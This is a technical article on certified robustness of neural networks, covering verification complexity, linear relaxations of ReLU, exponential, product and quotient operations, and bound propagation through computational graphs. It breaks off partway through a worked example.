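# Certified robustness of neural networks: computing provable bounds under perturbation, and what they guarantee for Transformers and text models

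## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's output keeps a stated property, usually its predicted class, for every input in a stated set of changed inputs, called the perturbation set. This set is normally infinite, so testing can check only some of its members and may miss one that violates the property.

Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples. A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the prediction changes. Most defences rely on trials, in which a developer attacks the model, trains it on the attacks that worked and attacks it again. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial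 Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, argued for proofs partly because attackers had broken many such defences submitted to one machine-learning conference before review was complete.

### Networks, distances and words

A network computes its scores with neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. In much of the work on certificates, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If each ReLU's input had the same known sign across the whole perturbation set, the network could be replaced by a single linear function, and the worst case would be easy to find. But the same ReLU may receive a positive number for some members of the set and a negative number for others.

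Some neural networks have branches or skipped layers. To include them, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) treats a network as a computational graph. This is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Nodes without incoming arrows hold the inputs and weights. Every other node holds an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and takes its arguments from the nodes whose arrows point to it. Such graphs can describe both branched networks and plain stacks of layers, so a method that works on graphs does not have to be redesigned for each architecture.

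To say how far an input may change, one needs a distance. The ℓp distance between an original input $x_0$ and a changed input $x$ is

$$\|x-x_0\|_p = \Bigl(\sum_i |x_i-x_{0,i}|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The ℓp distance between an input and $x_0$ is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates for p = 1, the ordinary straight-line distance for p = 2, and the largest absolute change to any coordinate for p = ∞. The inputs within distance ε of $x_0$ form a ball, which in two dimensions is a diamond for p = 1, a circle for p = 2 and a square for p = ∞. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range, independently of the others.

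Words have no such distance, because they aren't numbers. A language model first replaces each word with a word embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and computes with the vectors. Current language models use the Transformer architecture, in which the computation at each position in a text can draw on all the other positions. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines its perturbation set in terms of the embeddings. It lets the embedding at each of several chosen positions in a sentence move anywhere within an ℓp ball and holds the rest of the sentence fixed. This is convenient mathematically, but most points in such a ball are not the embedding of any word, and the embedding of a synonym may well lie outside it. A proof about synonyms therefore needs a perturbation set that lists the allowed replacements.

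### The verification problem

Let $f_c(x)$ be the score of class $c$ at input $x$, let $y$ be the class that the network predicts at the original input, and let $S$ be the perturbation set. The margin of $y$ over a rival class $j$ is $f_y(x)-f_j(x)$. The prediction at $x$ is $y$ if all the margins there are positive, so the quantity of interest is the smallest value that each margin takes:

$$M_j = \min_{x\in S}\,\bigl(f_y(x)-f_j(x)\bigr).$$

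*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), formulates robustness verification this way. If $M_j$ is positive for every rival $j$, the prediction is the same throughout $S$. A classifier for the ten digits requires nine such minimisations per input.

The exact value of $M_j$ is more than one needs. Suppose that a cheaper computation yields a number $L_j$ together with a guarantee that $L_j \le M_j$. If $L_j$ is positive, then for every $x$ in $S$

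$$f_y(x)-f_j(x)\;\ge\;M_j\;\ge\;L_j\;>\;0,$$

and once this holds for every rival class, that is already the proof. A lower bound of 0.01 certifies the prediction just as well as a lower bound of 5.

An attempt at certification can fail even when the prediction is robust. Suppose a network has a single input number x and two classes, with scores ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x), and let $x_0 = 1$. For any non-negative x, the margin of the first class is (x + 1) − x = 1. A crude method finds a lower bound on this margin by treating the two scores separately and subtracting the highest value of the second from the lowest value of the first. If x may move between 0.75 and 1.25, the first score is at least 1.75 and the second at most 1.25, so the bound is 0.5 and the prediction is certified. If x may move between 0 and 2, the first score is at least 1 and the second at most 2, so the bound is −1 and the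 attempt fails, although the true margin is still 1 throughout this range. The method fails because it ignores that both scores depend on the same x.

### What the claim refers to

Interpreting a certificate requires knowing the model, the perturbation set and the output property. The proof applies to one particular set of weights, so it no longer holds for the network after further training. It also covers only inputs in the perturbation set. For example, a certificate for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 does not cover an image in which any pixel value has changed by 0.11, and it generally does not cover rotated images.

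The output property need not be a constant class. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and give navigation advice. The researchers proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. This claim covers a region of flight situations that is not centred on an original input. The yearly competition for verification tools allows both kinds of claim, because each problem consists of a network, a specification with conditions on the inputs and outputs, and a time limit (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

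### Soundness, completeness and the price of an exact answer

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, here a member of the perturbation set for which the property fails. (Some methods guarantee soundness only with a stated high probability, such as 99.9 per cent.)

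Of these, only soundness is indispensable, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for running out of time, but loses 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it, which the organisers then run through the network. The burden falls on that tool because a counterexample takes one evaluation to check, whereas there is no comparably simple test for a proof over infinitely many inputs.

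The obvious way to achieve completeness for a ReLU network is to fix each ReLU as either positive or zero, which makes the network linear, and check every case with linear programming. But n ReLUs can produce $2^n$ cases, and the aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, splits on a ReLU only when it has to, and in their tests of the aircraft properties the nesting of splits stayed well below 300. Solving time could still rise steeply. For one input to an aircraft network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 alters the advice. At a distance of 0.1, the proof took 14,560 seconds, about four hours.

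There is little hope of avoiding such growth for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that verification is NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so as to satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. A clause turns into a small piece of network. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

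equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Add up the outputs for n clauses, and the sum reaches n exactly when some choice satisfies them all. A fast, exact way to decide whether any input brings the output to n would therefore solve 3-SAT fast as well, and no one has an algorithm that does this in general.

The original proof had flaws. For example, it relied on guessing a real-valued input without limiting how many digits that input might need. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding an input that violates a property. Proving that the property holds for every input is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it is coNP-complete for ReLU networks only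 four neurons wide.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that it is also NP-hard to approximate a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, adding small Gaussian noise to every weight does not make exact verification fast for all networks, so finely tuned weights do not fully explain the worst-case hardness. Both results concern worst cases, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are typically hard to verify.

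Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden neurons. The exact solvers of that year, which used logical satisfiability or integer programming, raised this to a few hundred. Around 2018, much of the effort went into lower bounds. Interval methods track the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron, while linear relaxations, of which Wong and Kolter's was an early one, enclose each nonlinear operation between linear functions. In 2020, Shi and colleagues published the first verifier for Transformers, and Xu and colleagues extended linear bounds to general computational graphs. Later work combined these bounds with exact reasoning. For example, α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, uses them with a search through cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the competition's seventh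 round, held in Lisbon in 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### What a failed proof leaves open

When an incomplete verifier returns "not verified", either an adversarial example exists or the bound was too loose, and the user cannot tell which from the result alone. The two-class network above is robust because its true margin is 1, but the verifier returns "not verified" because the computed bound is −1.

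The share of inputs certified can depend heavily on the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) tested two approaches on the same network, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A verifier based on semidefinite programming, a comparatively tight relaxation that requires a lot of computation, certified 22 per cent of the inputs. Running a less demanding verifier first, and the semidefinite one only where the first had failed, certified 36 per cent. Part of the difference arose because the semidefinite verifier did not converge on some inputs, so not all of its failures were evidence about the network.

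For a whole test set, three figures need separating. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that carry a certificate. True robust accuracy is the share for which the network gives the correct class throughout the perturbation set. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after someone has tried a particular attack. They stand in a fixed order:

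**certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.**

The left-hand side follows from soundness. If the network classifies an input correctly and a sound verifier has certified it, then every member of its perturbation set receives the same class, so the input also counts towards true robust accuracy. The right-hand side holds because an input that is robust against every change in the set is robust against whichever change the attack tried. Some inputs that survive the attack might fail against a better one. In Maleki and Adibi's example the upper bound was 48 per cent, so the true figure is between 36 and 48 per cent.

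A complete verifier that finishes on every input turns the left inequality into an equality. An attack that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists does the same for the right inequality, and Li and colleagues observe that such an attack would itself amount to complete verification. The order holds only if all the figures refer to the same network, test inputs and perturbation set. For example, an attacker who may change pixels by 0.2 can push empirical accuracy below the accuracy certified for 0.1 without contradicting the certificate.

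### One input at a time

Certified accuracy is a statistic about a test set. Each certificate covers one input and the perturbation set around it, so a certified accuracy of 90 per cent does not certify a new image. Katz and colleagues tried global certification, which covers all inputs at once by placing two copies of the network side by side, but they succeeded only on small networks.

One can, however, run the verifier on the new image without knowing its true label. Wong and Kolter take $y$ to be the class the network predicts and bound its margins over the other classes. If all the bounds are positive, no input within ε receives a different class. This proves that the prediction is constant, but not that it is correct. For example, a network that mistakes a 7 for a 1 can have a valid certificate that it will make the same mistake on every image within ε.

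Even so, the procedure can detect adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker produced the image $x$ by moving a clean image by at most ε. Distance is symmetric, so the clean image lies in the ball around $x$, and a certificate at $x$ shows that the attack did not change the predicted class. An operator who flags every image that lacks a certificate will therefore catch every adversarial example within ε, along with some harmless images. For one network that Wong and Kolter trained for provable bounds, at most 5.8 per cent of the MNIST test digits were misclassified or lacked a certificate at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, so false alarms on unaltered digits could not exceed that share. On networks without such training, according to Li and colleagues, verifiers tend either to run for a very long time or to return bounds too loose to be useful.

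## Bounding a single operation

The bound of −1 in the two-class example came from replacing each score with its lowest and highest value. Any verifier that works with bounds needs a similar replacement for every operation in the network, such as a weighted sum, a ReLU or a product. Given a range for each input, the replacement must give limits on the output that hold for every combination of inputs in those ranges.

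These limits can be numbers, as in interval arithmetic, or linear functions of the operation's inputs, as in a linear relaxation. The linear functions take more memory and computation, but they capture how the output changes with the inputs. In the two-class example, they would give the true margin of 1.

### Weighted sums

An affine operation multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and adds a constant: z = Wx + b. Suppose each input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. To make an output as small as possible, set every input with a positive weight to its lowest value and every input with a negative weight to its highest. Let $W^+ = \max(0,W)$ hold the positive weights, with zeros elsewhere, and $W^- = \min(0,W)$ the negative ones. Then

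$$\underline z = W^+ l + W^- u + b,\qquad \overline z = W^+ u + W^- l + b,$$

which is how Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, write the rule. For z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 2], the lower limit is 0 − 6 + 1 = −5 and the upper limit is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

An equivalent version uses the centre μ and radius r of each input range. The output's centre is Wμ + b and its radius is |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix products instead of four. In the example, the output's centre is 0.5 and its radius is 5.5, which gives [−5, 6] again. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents the rule this way and credits it to *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU or the exponential,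 the output bounds are just the function's values at the two ends of the input range.

For any one output, these rules are exact. The bounds can become loose when the next operation combines several outputs, because the intervals don't record that the outputs depend on the same inputs. For example, let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Each of a and b ranges over [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic puts a + b in [−4, 4]. But a + b equals 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2].

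*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) expresses this loss in terms of the weight matrices. For two consecutive affine layers, the best possible radius is |W₂W₁|r, since multiplying the matrices first lets terms of opposite sign cancel. Interval arithmetic computes |W₂||W₁|r, which prevents this cancellation by taking absolute values before multiplying. A linear relaxation avoids the problem because an affine operation is already linear and can serve as its own upper and lower bound. As Boetius and colleagues note, linear bounds add no error across any number of consecutive linear functions.

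### ReLU

Let x now stand for the number that enters a single ReLU, and suppose that it lies in [l, u]. There are three cases.

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active. It equals x, so x is both the upper and the lower bound.
- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is always inactive, and both bounds are 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. It may be active or inactive, and no single line matches it over the whole range.

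Only an unstable ReLU introduces error. For the upper bound, draw the chord, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(x-l).$$

It is valid because ReLU is convex, and the graph of a convex function never rises above the line between two of its points. For the lower bound, take a line through the origin,

$$\alpha x\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

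The line αx is a valid lower bound when its slope α is between 0 and 1. A slope above 1 would put the line above x when x is positive, and a slope below 0 would put it above 0 when x is negative. According to *Fastened CROWN* (2019), every slope from 0 to 1 gives a tightest lower line, meaning that no other valid line improves on it throughout the range.

If l = −10 and u = 18, the chord is (18/28)(x + 10), which is about 6.4 at x = 0, where the ReLU is 0. With α = 0, the chord and the lower line enclose a triangle with base 28 and height 18, so its area is 252. With α = 1, the gap between them shrinks from 10 at x = −10 to 0 at x = 18, so the area is ½ · 28 · 10 = 140.

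| Enclosure of ReLU on [−10, 18] | Upper limit | Lower limit | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interval | 18 | 0 | 504 |
| Linear, α = 0 | (18/28)(x + 10) | 0 | 252 |
| Linear, α = 18/28 | (18/28)(x + 10) | (18/28)x | 180 |
| Linear, α = 1 | (18/28)(x + 10) | x | 140 |
| Triangle | (18/28)(x + 10) | 0 and x together | 90 |

The last row is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) describes it by three constraints, which on the range [−1, 1] are y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ ½(x + 1). The drawback is that a verifier that keeps both lower lines has to solve a linear program, whereas one that substitutes a single line for each ReLU gets a single linear function of the network's input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) tested small networks in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General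 Activation Functions* and found that a method that solved such programs for every neuron was orders of magnitude slower than the single-line methods.

All of these lines depend on l and u, so a verifier needs the range of a ReLU's input before it can relax the ReLU. Xu and colleagues make the same point for nonlinear operations in general. The range must be sound. If x could reach 20 in the example above, the ReLU would output 20 while the chord gives only 19.3, and any proof that used the chord would be invalid. A range that is sound but too wide keeps the relaxation valid but makes it looser. The triangle's area is ½|l|u, so doubling both l and u quadruples it.

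### The smaller-area rule

Which slope should a verifier use? At the left end of the range, the gap between the chord and the lower line is α|l|, and at the right end it is (1 − α)u. The enclosed area is therefore

$$A(\alpha)=\frac{u-l}{2}\,\bigl(\alpha|l|+(1-\alpha)u\bigr).$$

This is linear in α, so its minimum is at an endpoint, which is α = 1 if u > |l| and α = 0 if u < |l|. Zhang and colleagues' verifier, CROWN, uses this rule and sets α = 1 when u = |l|. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same choice in DeepPoly, another widely used verifier.

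CROWN's predecessor, Fast-Lin, always drew the lower line parallel to the chord, as in the third row of the table. Fast-Lin is otherwise a special case of CROWN, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the slope. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest distance ε that each method could certify against a randomly chosen rival class, averaged over the correctly classified images in a sample of 100. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, CROWN raised the average ℓ∞ distance by 26 per cent, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and increased the computing time from 9 to 17 seconds. On a four-layer MNIST network, the gains in distance were 19 to 21 per cent, depending on the norm.

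However, a smaller area does not guarantee a better bound. On [−10, 18] the rule sets α = 1, which makes the lower line x. This line gives a lower bound of −10 on the ReLU's output, although a ReLU is never negative and the plain interval correctly gives 0. For the expression ReLU(x) − x, the same line gives x − x = 0, which is the true minimum, whereas α = 0 and the plain interval both give −18. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the output, which the area does not measure.

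*Fastened CROWN* reports that, in experiments, tighter lines at individual neurons sometimes loosen the final bound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, applied the smaller-area rule to a similar choice in Transformers. It helped on most tasks, but on a few the certified distance was smaller than with a fixed choice. Newer verifiers often optimise α, which the section on tightening covers.

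Interval bounds can still be useful alongside a linear relaxation. Both are sound, so a verifier can compute a neuron's lower limit with each method and keep the higher one.

### Smooth functions

The argument for the chord used only convexity, so it applies equally to the exponential. On [0, 1], the line between the endpoints is 1 + (e − 1)x, or about 1 + 1.718x. For the lower bound, use a tangent, since a convex function never falls below any of its tangents. The tangent at the midpoint, x = 0.5, is

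$$\sqrt e\,(x+0.5)\;\approx\;1.649x+0.824.$$

Drawing the tangent at the midpoint minimises the area between the two lines. The area under a line over a fixed range depends only on the line's height at the midpoint, and no valid lower line can be above the curve there. Here the chord and tangent enclose an area of about 0.21, while the plain interval, [1, 2.718], encloses 1.72, about eight times as much. The interval again gives the better minimum, because the tangent falls to 0.824 at x = 0, where the exponential is 1.

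For a concave function such as the square root, the chord is the lower bound and a tangent is the upper bound. Sigmoid, tanh and arctan are S-shaped, convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the input range lies on one side of zero, a chord and a tangent still bound the function. If it includes zero, the chord may cross the curve. For tanh on [−1, 2], the chord is at −0.19 when x = 0, but tanh(0) is 0, so the chord cannot be an upper bound.

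Zhang and colleagues handle this case by taking a line from the left endpoint that touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The slope of the line must equal the slope of the curve at d:

$$\frac{\sigma(d)-\sigma(l)}{d-l}=\sigma'(d).$$

The tangent point d has no closed formula, so the verifier finds it by binary search. If d lies beyond u, the chord is a valid upper bound. The lower bound mirrors this construction, with a line from the right endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≤ 0. In the tanh example, the upper line touches the curve near x = 0.46 and has a slope of about 0.82. At x = 2 the line reaches 1.69, even though tanh never exceeds 1. The interval's upper limit of 0.964 is much tighter there, but it is constant, so it doesn't capture how the output falls as x decreases.

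A binary search finds d only approximately, and an error in the wrong direction would let the line cross the curve. Stopping at a d slightly too large and using the tangent there is safer, since the tangent then passes just above the left endpoint. Zhang and colleagues report that these smooth functions take about 20 per cent more computing time than ReLU.

They also tried parabolas, which can follow a curve more closely than lines. But a parabola leaves a quadratic function to minimise over the perturbation set, and that problem is not convex unless one chooses the signs of the squared terms carefully. Lines leave a linear function, whose minimum over an ℓp ball has a closed formula.

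### Products and quotients

In everything so far, the operation was linear or had a single uncertain input. Transformers also multiply uncertain quantities by each other. Let x lie in [l, u] and y in [l′, u′]. The differences x − l, u − x, y − l′ and u′ − y are all non-negative, so any product of two of them is non-negative as well. Expanding (x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0 and moving everything except xy to the other side gives xy ≥ l′x + ly − ll′, which is a plane below the product. The other pairings work in the same way:

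$$\begin{aligned}
(x-l)(y-l')\ge 0 &\;\Rightarrow\; xy\ge l'x+ly-ll'\\
(u-x)(u'-y)\ge 0 &\;\Rightarrow\; xy\ge u'x+uy-uu'\\
(x-l)(u'-y)\ge 0 &\;\Rightarrow\; xy\le u'x+ly-lu'\\
(u-x)(y-l')\ge 0 &\;\Rightarrow\; xy\le l'x+uy-ul'
\end{aligned}$$

For x in [−1, 2] and y in [1, 3], the lower planes for the product xy are x − y + 1 and 3x + 2y − 6, and the upper planes are 3x − y + 3 and x + 2y − 2.

The error of each plane is the product from which it was derived. The plane x − y + 1 is below xy by (x + 1)(y − 1), so it is exact wherever x = −1 or y = 1. Its error is largest at the opposite corner, (2, 3), where it gives 0 and the true product is 6. The plane 3x + 2y − 6 is exact at that corner and has an error of 6 at (−1, 1). Both planes have an average error of 1.5 over the rectangle. Shi and colleagues proved that the two lower planes always have equal average error and that no other lower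 plane has a smaller one. The same holds for the upper planes. Shi and colleagues use the planes with l as the coefficient of y. Liu and colleagues also use the other two and weighted averages, which are equally valid. The section on Transformers covers the choice between them.

For x in [−1, 2] and y in [1, 3], interval arithmetic computes xy at all four corners, which gives −1, −3, 2 and 6, and returns [−3, 6]. This is exact for the product alone. The planes x − y + 1 and 3x + 2y − 6 are both lower bounds on xy. The first has the same minimum of −3, but the second can fall to −7. If the network then computes xy − x, the first plane gives the lower bound (x − y + 1) − x = 1 − y, which is at least −2, the true minimum. Subtracting intervals gives a looser bound of −3 − 2 = −5.

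The planes treat x and y as independent. If both factors are the same quantity, bounding x² as a convex function of one variable is better. On [−1, 1], for example, the tangent at zero gives the lower bound x² ≥ 0, whereas the product planes become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, which each fall to −3.

Division has no equally simple set of planes. For a product, one can verify a plane by checking the four corners of the rectangle, because the gap between the product and the plane is always smallest at a corner. Shi and colleagues point out that this fails for x/y. For x in [1, 2] and y in [1, 3], the plane (4 − y)/3 does not exceed x/y at any corner, but at x = 1 and y = 2 it is about 0.67, which is above the quotient of 0.5.

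Their solution is to treat x/y as x times 1/y. For positive y the reciprocal is convex, so chord and tangent apply. Return to x in [−1, 2] and y in [1, 3], and write r for 1/y, which lies in [1/3, 1]. The first product rule gives xr ≥ x/3 − r + 1/3. Because r has a negative coefficient here, a lower bound on the whole expression needs an upper bound on r, and the chord supplies one: r ≤ (4 − y)/3. Substituting it gives

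$$\frac{x}{y}\;\ge\;\frac{x+y}{3}-1.$$

At x = −1, this bound is exact for y = 1 and y = 3. Between those values it is slightly low, because the chord adds its own error to that of the product plane. At y = 2, for example, the bound is −0.67 instead of −0.5.

The method requires a denominator whose range excludes zero, since otherwise the quotient has no finite bound. In a Transformer's softmax, which turns scores into proportions, the denominator is a sum of exponentials and is always positive, but its computed lower bound can be zero or negative. For example, the midpoint tangent to the exponential on [0, 4] is e²(x − 1), which is −7.4 at x = 0. Shi and colleagues move the point of tangency left whenever necessary to keep it below l + 1, where l is the lower end of the input range. This keeps the tangent positive over the whole range. On [0, 4] they would place the point at 0.99. The bound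 is then looser at the upper end. At x = 4, where the exponential is 54.6, the tangent drops from 22.2 to 10.8.

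## Carrying bounds through the whole network

To bound a margin, a verifier has to chain the rules for single operations through everything that lies between the input and the output. Until 2020 researchers derived this chain by hand for each type of network, and published separate programs for residual networks, recurrent networks and Transformers. Xu and colleagues replaced these with one algorithm for any computational graph whose operations have a known relaxation. Their library, auto_LiRPA, reads a model written in the PyTorch framework and computes its bounds automatically, much as PyTorch computes gradients. (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis.)

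The algorithm produces two linear functions of the input that enclose the output over the whole perturbation set S:

$$\underline W x+\underline b\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\;\overline W x+\overline b\qquad\text{for all }x\in S.$$

A verifier can compute the bounds in forward mode, working from the input to the output, or in backward mode, working from the output back to the input.

### Forward mode

In forward mode, the verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for every node, each a linear function of the network's input. An input node is its own lower and upper bound. For any other node, the verifier takes the bounds of the nodes that feed into it, computing them first if necessary, and substitutes them into the rule for that node's operation.

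Suppose a node computes z = 2h₁ − 3h₂, and h₁ and h₂ have linear bounds. The lower bound on z is twice the lower bound of h₁ minus three times the upper bound of h₂. If a ReLU follows, the verifier substitutes the upper bound of z into the chord to get the ReLU's upper bound, which is valid because the chord's slope is positive.

The procedure is simple, but it can lose information at weighted sums. The lower bound on z combines a low h₁ with a high h₂, and the relaxations behind those two bounds may rely on contradictory assumptions about a neuron that feeds both.

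### Backward mode

Backward mode starts with the quantity of interest and traces how it depends on earlier and earlier nodes. For a certificate, this quantity should be the margin rather than the separate scores. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final layer's weights for the rival class from those for the predicted class, which turns the margin into a single output.

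Write $h_i(x)$ for the value of node i and o for the output node. The algorithm keeps a matrix of coefficients $A_i$ for each node and a constant d, such that

$$\sum_i A_i\,h_i(x)+d\;\le\;h_o(x)\qquad\text{for all }x\in S.$$

At the start, $A_o$ is the identity matrix and everything else is zero, so the inequality just states that $h_o \le h_o$. The algorithm then processes one node at a time:

1. Replace the term $A_i h_i(x)$ by a linear lower bound in the nodes that feed node i.
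2. Add the resulting coefficients to those that these predecessors already hold.
3. Add the resulting constant to d, and set $A_i$ to zero.

If node i is a weighted sum, $h_i = W h_j + b$, the replacement is exact. The predecessor receives $A_i W$ and the constant grows by $A_i b$. If node i applies a nonlinear function σ to $h_j$, the replacement uses the two lines that enclose it, $\underline\alpha h_j+\underline\beta \le \sigma(h_j)\le \overline\alpha h_j+\overline\beta$. A positive coefficient needs the lower line and a negative one needs the upper line:

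$$A_i^+(\underline\alpha h_j+\underline\beta)+A_i^-(\overline\alpha h_j+\overline\beta)\;\le\;A_i\,\sigma(h_j).$$

The upper bound on the output has its own coefficients, with the two lines exchanged.

Where branches meet, their coefficients add, as the two-class network from the beginning shows. Its margin is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 2. The coefficients at the two ReLUs are 1 and −1. Both ReLUs are always active, so the coefficients pass through unchanged and cancel at x. This leaves the constant 1, which is the true margin, whereas interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −1.

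### Why a node has to wait

A node may feed several later nodes, and the algorithm processes it only after all of them. Suppose that a hidden neuron h receives the coefficient −3.5 from one successor and 2 from another. If the algorithm adds these first, it relaxes −1.5h and needs only the upper line. If it relaxed the two terms separately, it would use the upper line for −3.5h and the lower line for 2h. The result would still be valid, but looser, because it would combine a high value of h with a low value of the same h.

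To enforce the order, the algorithm first sweeps back from the output and counts each node's successors, ignoring any that do not influence the output. Whenever it processes a node, it lowers the count of each predecessor by one. A node enters the queue when its count reaches zero.

Xu and colleagues prove soundness by induction. The inequality for the output holds at the start because both sides are equal. Each step replaces one term with something that is never larger on S, so the inequality still holds. When the algorithm stops, only input nodes should have non-zero coefficients, which gives a lower bound that is linear in the input.

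We still have to show that the algorithm reaches every other node exactly once. We leave out nodes that do not influence the output and number the rest so that each arrow points from a lower number to a higher one, with the output last. We assume that the algorithm processes every node from number i upwards exactly once. The successors of node i − 1 all have higher numbers, so the count of node i − 1 reaches zero and the node enters the queue. It cannot enter again, because the algorithm processes no successor twice. Its coefficients therefore stay at zero once the algorithm has passed it.

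The argument assumes that each relaxation is valid, which in turn requires sound ranges for the hidden neurons.

### Turning the linear function into a number

The last step is concretisation, which minimises the linear lower bound over the perturbation set. Let the bound for one output be a·x + b and let the set be the ℓp ball of radius ε around $x_0$. Writing x = x₀ + δ splits the bound into a fixed part, a·x₀ + b, and the part a·δ that the perturbation controls. Hölder's inequality limits the second part:

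$$|a\cdot\delta|\;\le\;\|a\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|a\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The norm with exponent q is called the dual of the norm with exponent p. The minimum is therefore at least

$$a\cdot x_0+b-\varepsilon\|a\|_q ,$$

and the maximum of a linear upper bound has the same form with a plus sign.

This is the exact minimum, because some perturbation attains it. For p = ∞, that perturbation moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which lowers the bound by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For p = 2, it moves the input by ε in the direction opposite to a. For p = 1, it changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute coefficient, moving it by ε against that coefficient's sign. With a = (3, −4), the largest reductions are 7ε for p = ∞, 5ε for p = 2 and 4ε for p = 1.

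If every coordinate has its own lower and upper limit, the interval rule for weighted sums gives the exact minimum instead. This is useful for images, where a pixel near black can't become much darker. A set of allowed word replacements needs a different method only for this final step.

Concretisation is exact for a single linear function over a ball or box, so any looseness in the final bound comes from the relaxations or from how the verifier combined them.

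### A worked example

Xu and colleagues illustrate the methods with a network of two inputs, two hidden layers and one output. It has no added constants:

$$\begin{aligned}
a_1&=2x_1+x_2, & a_2&=-3x_1+4x_2, & r_i&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i),\\
b_1&=4r_1-2r_2, & b_2&=2r_1+r_2, & s_i&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i),\\
&&&& y&=-2s_1+s_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2 around (0, 1), so x₁ lies in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]. The lower bound for every unstable ReLU is the line with slope 0.

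Interval arithmetic gives a₁ ∈ [−5, 7] and a₂ ∈ [−10, 18] for the first weighted sums. After the ReLUs, r₁ is in [0, 7] and r₂ is in [0, 18], so b₁ ∈ [4·0 − 2·18, 4·7 − 2·0] = [−36, 28] and b₂ ∈ [0, 14 + 18] = [0, 32]. Applying ReLU again gives s₁ ∈ [0, 28] and s₂ ∈ [0, 32], so y is in [−56, 32].

The upper limit of 32 on b₂ requires r₁ = 7 and r₂ = 18 at the same input, but r₁ reaches 7 only at the corner (2, 3) and r₂ reaches 18 only at (−2, 3). The interval method bounds r₁ and r₂ separately, so it doesn't rule out this impossible combination. The largest value b₂ actually takes is 20.

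**Forward mode.** The ranges of a₁ and a₂ are the same as before. The chords are

$$r_1\le\tfrac{7}{12}(a_1+5),\qquad r_2\le\tfrac{9}{14}(a_2+10),$$

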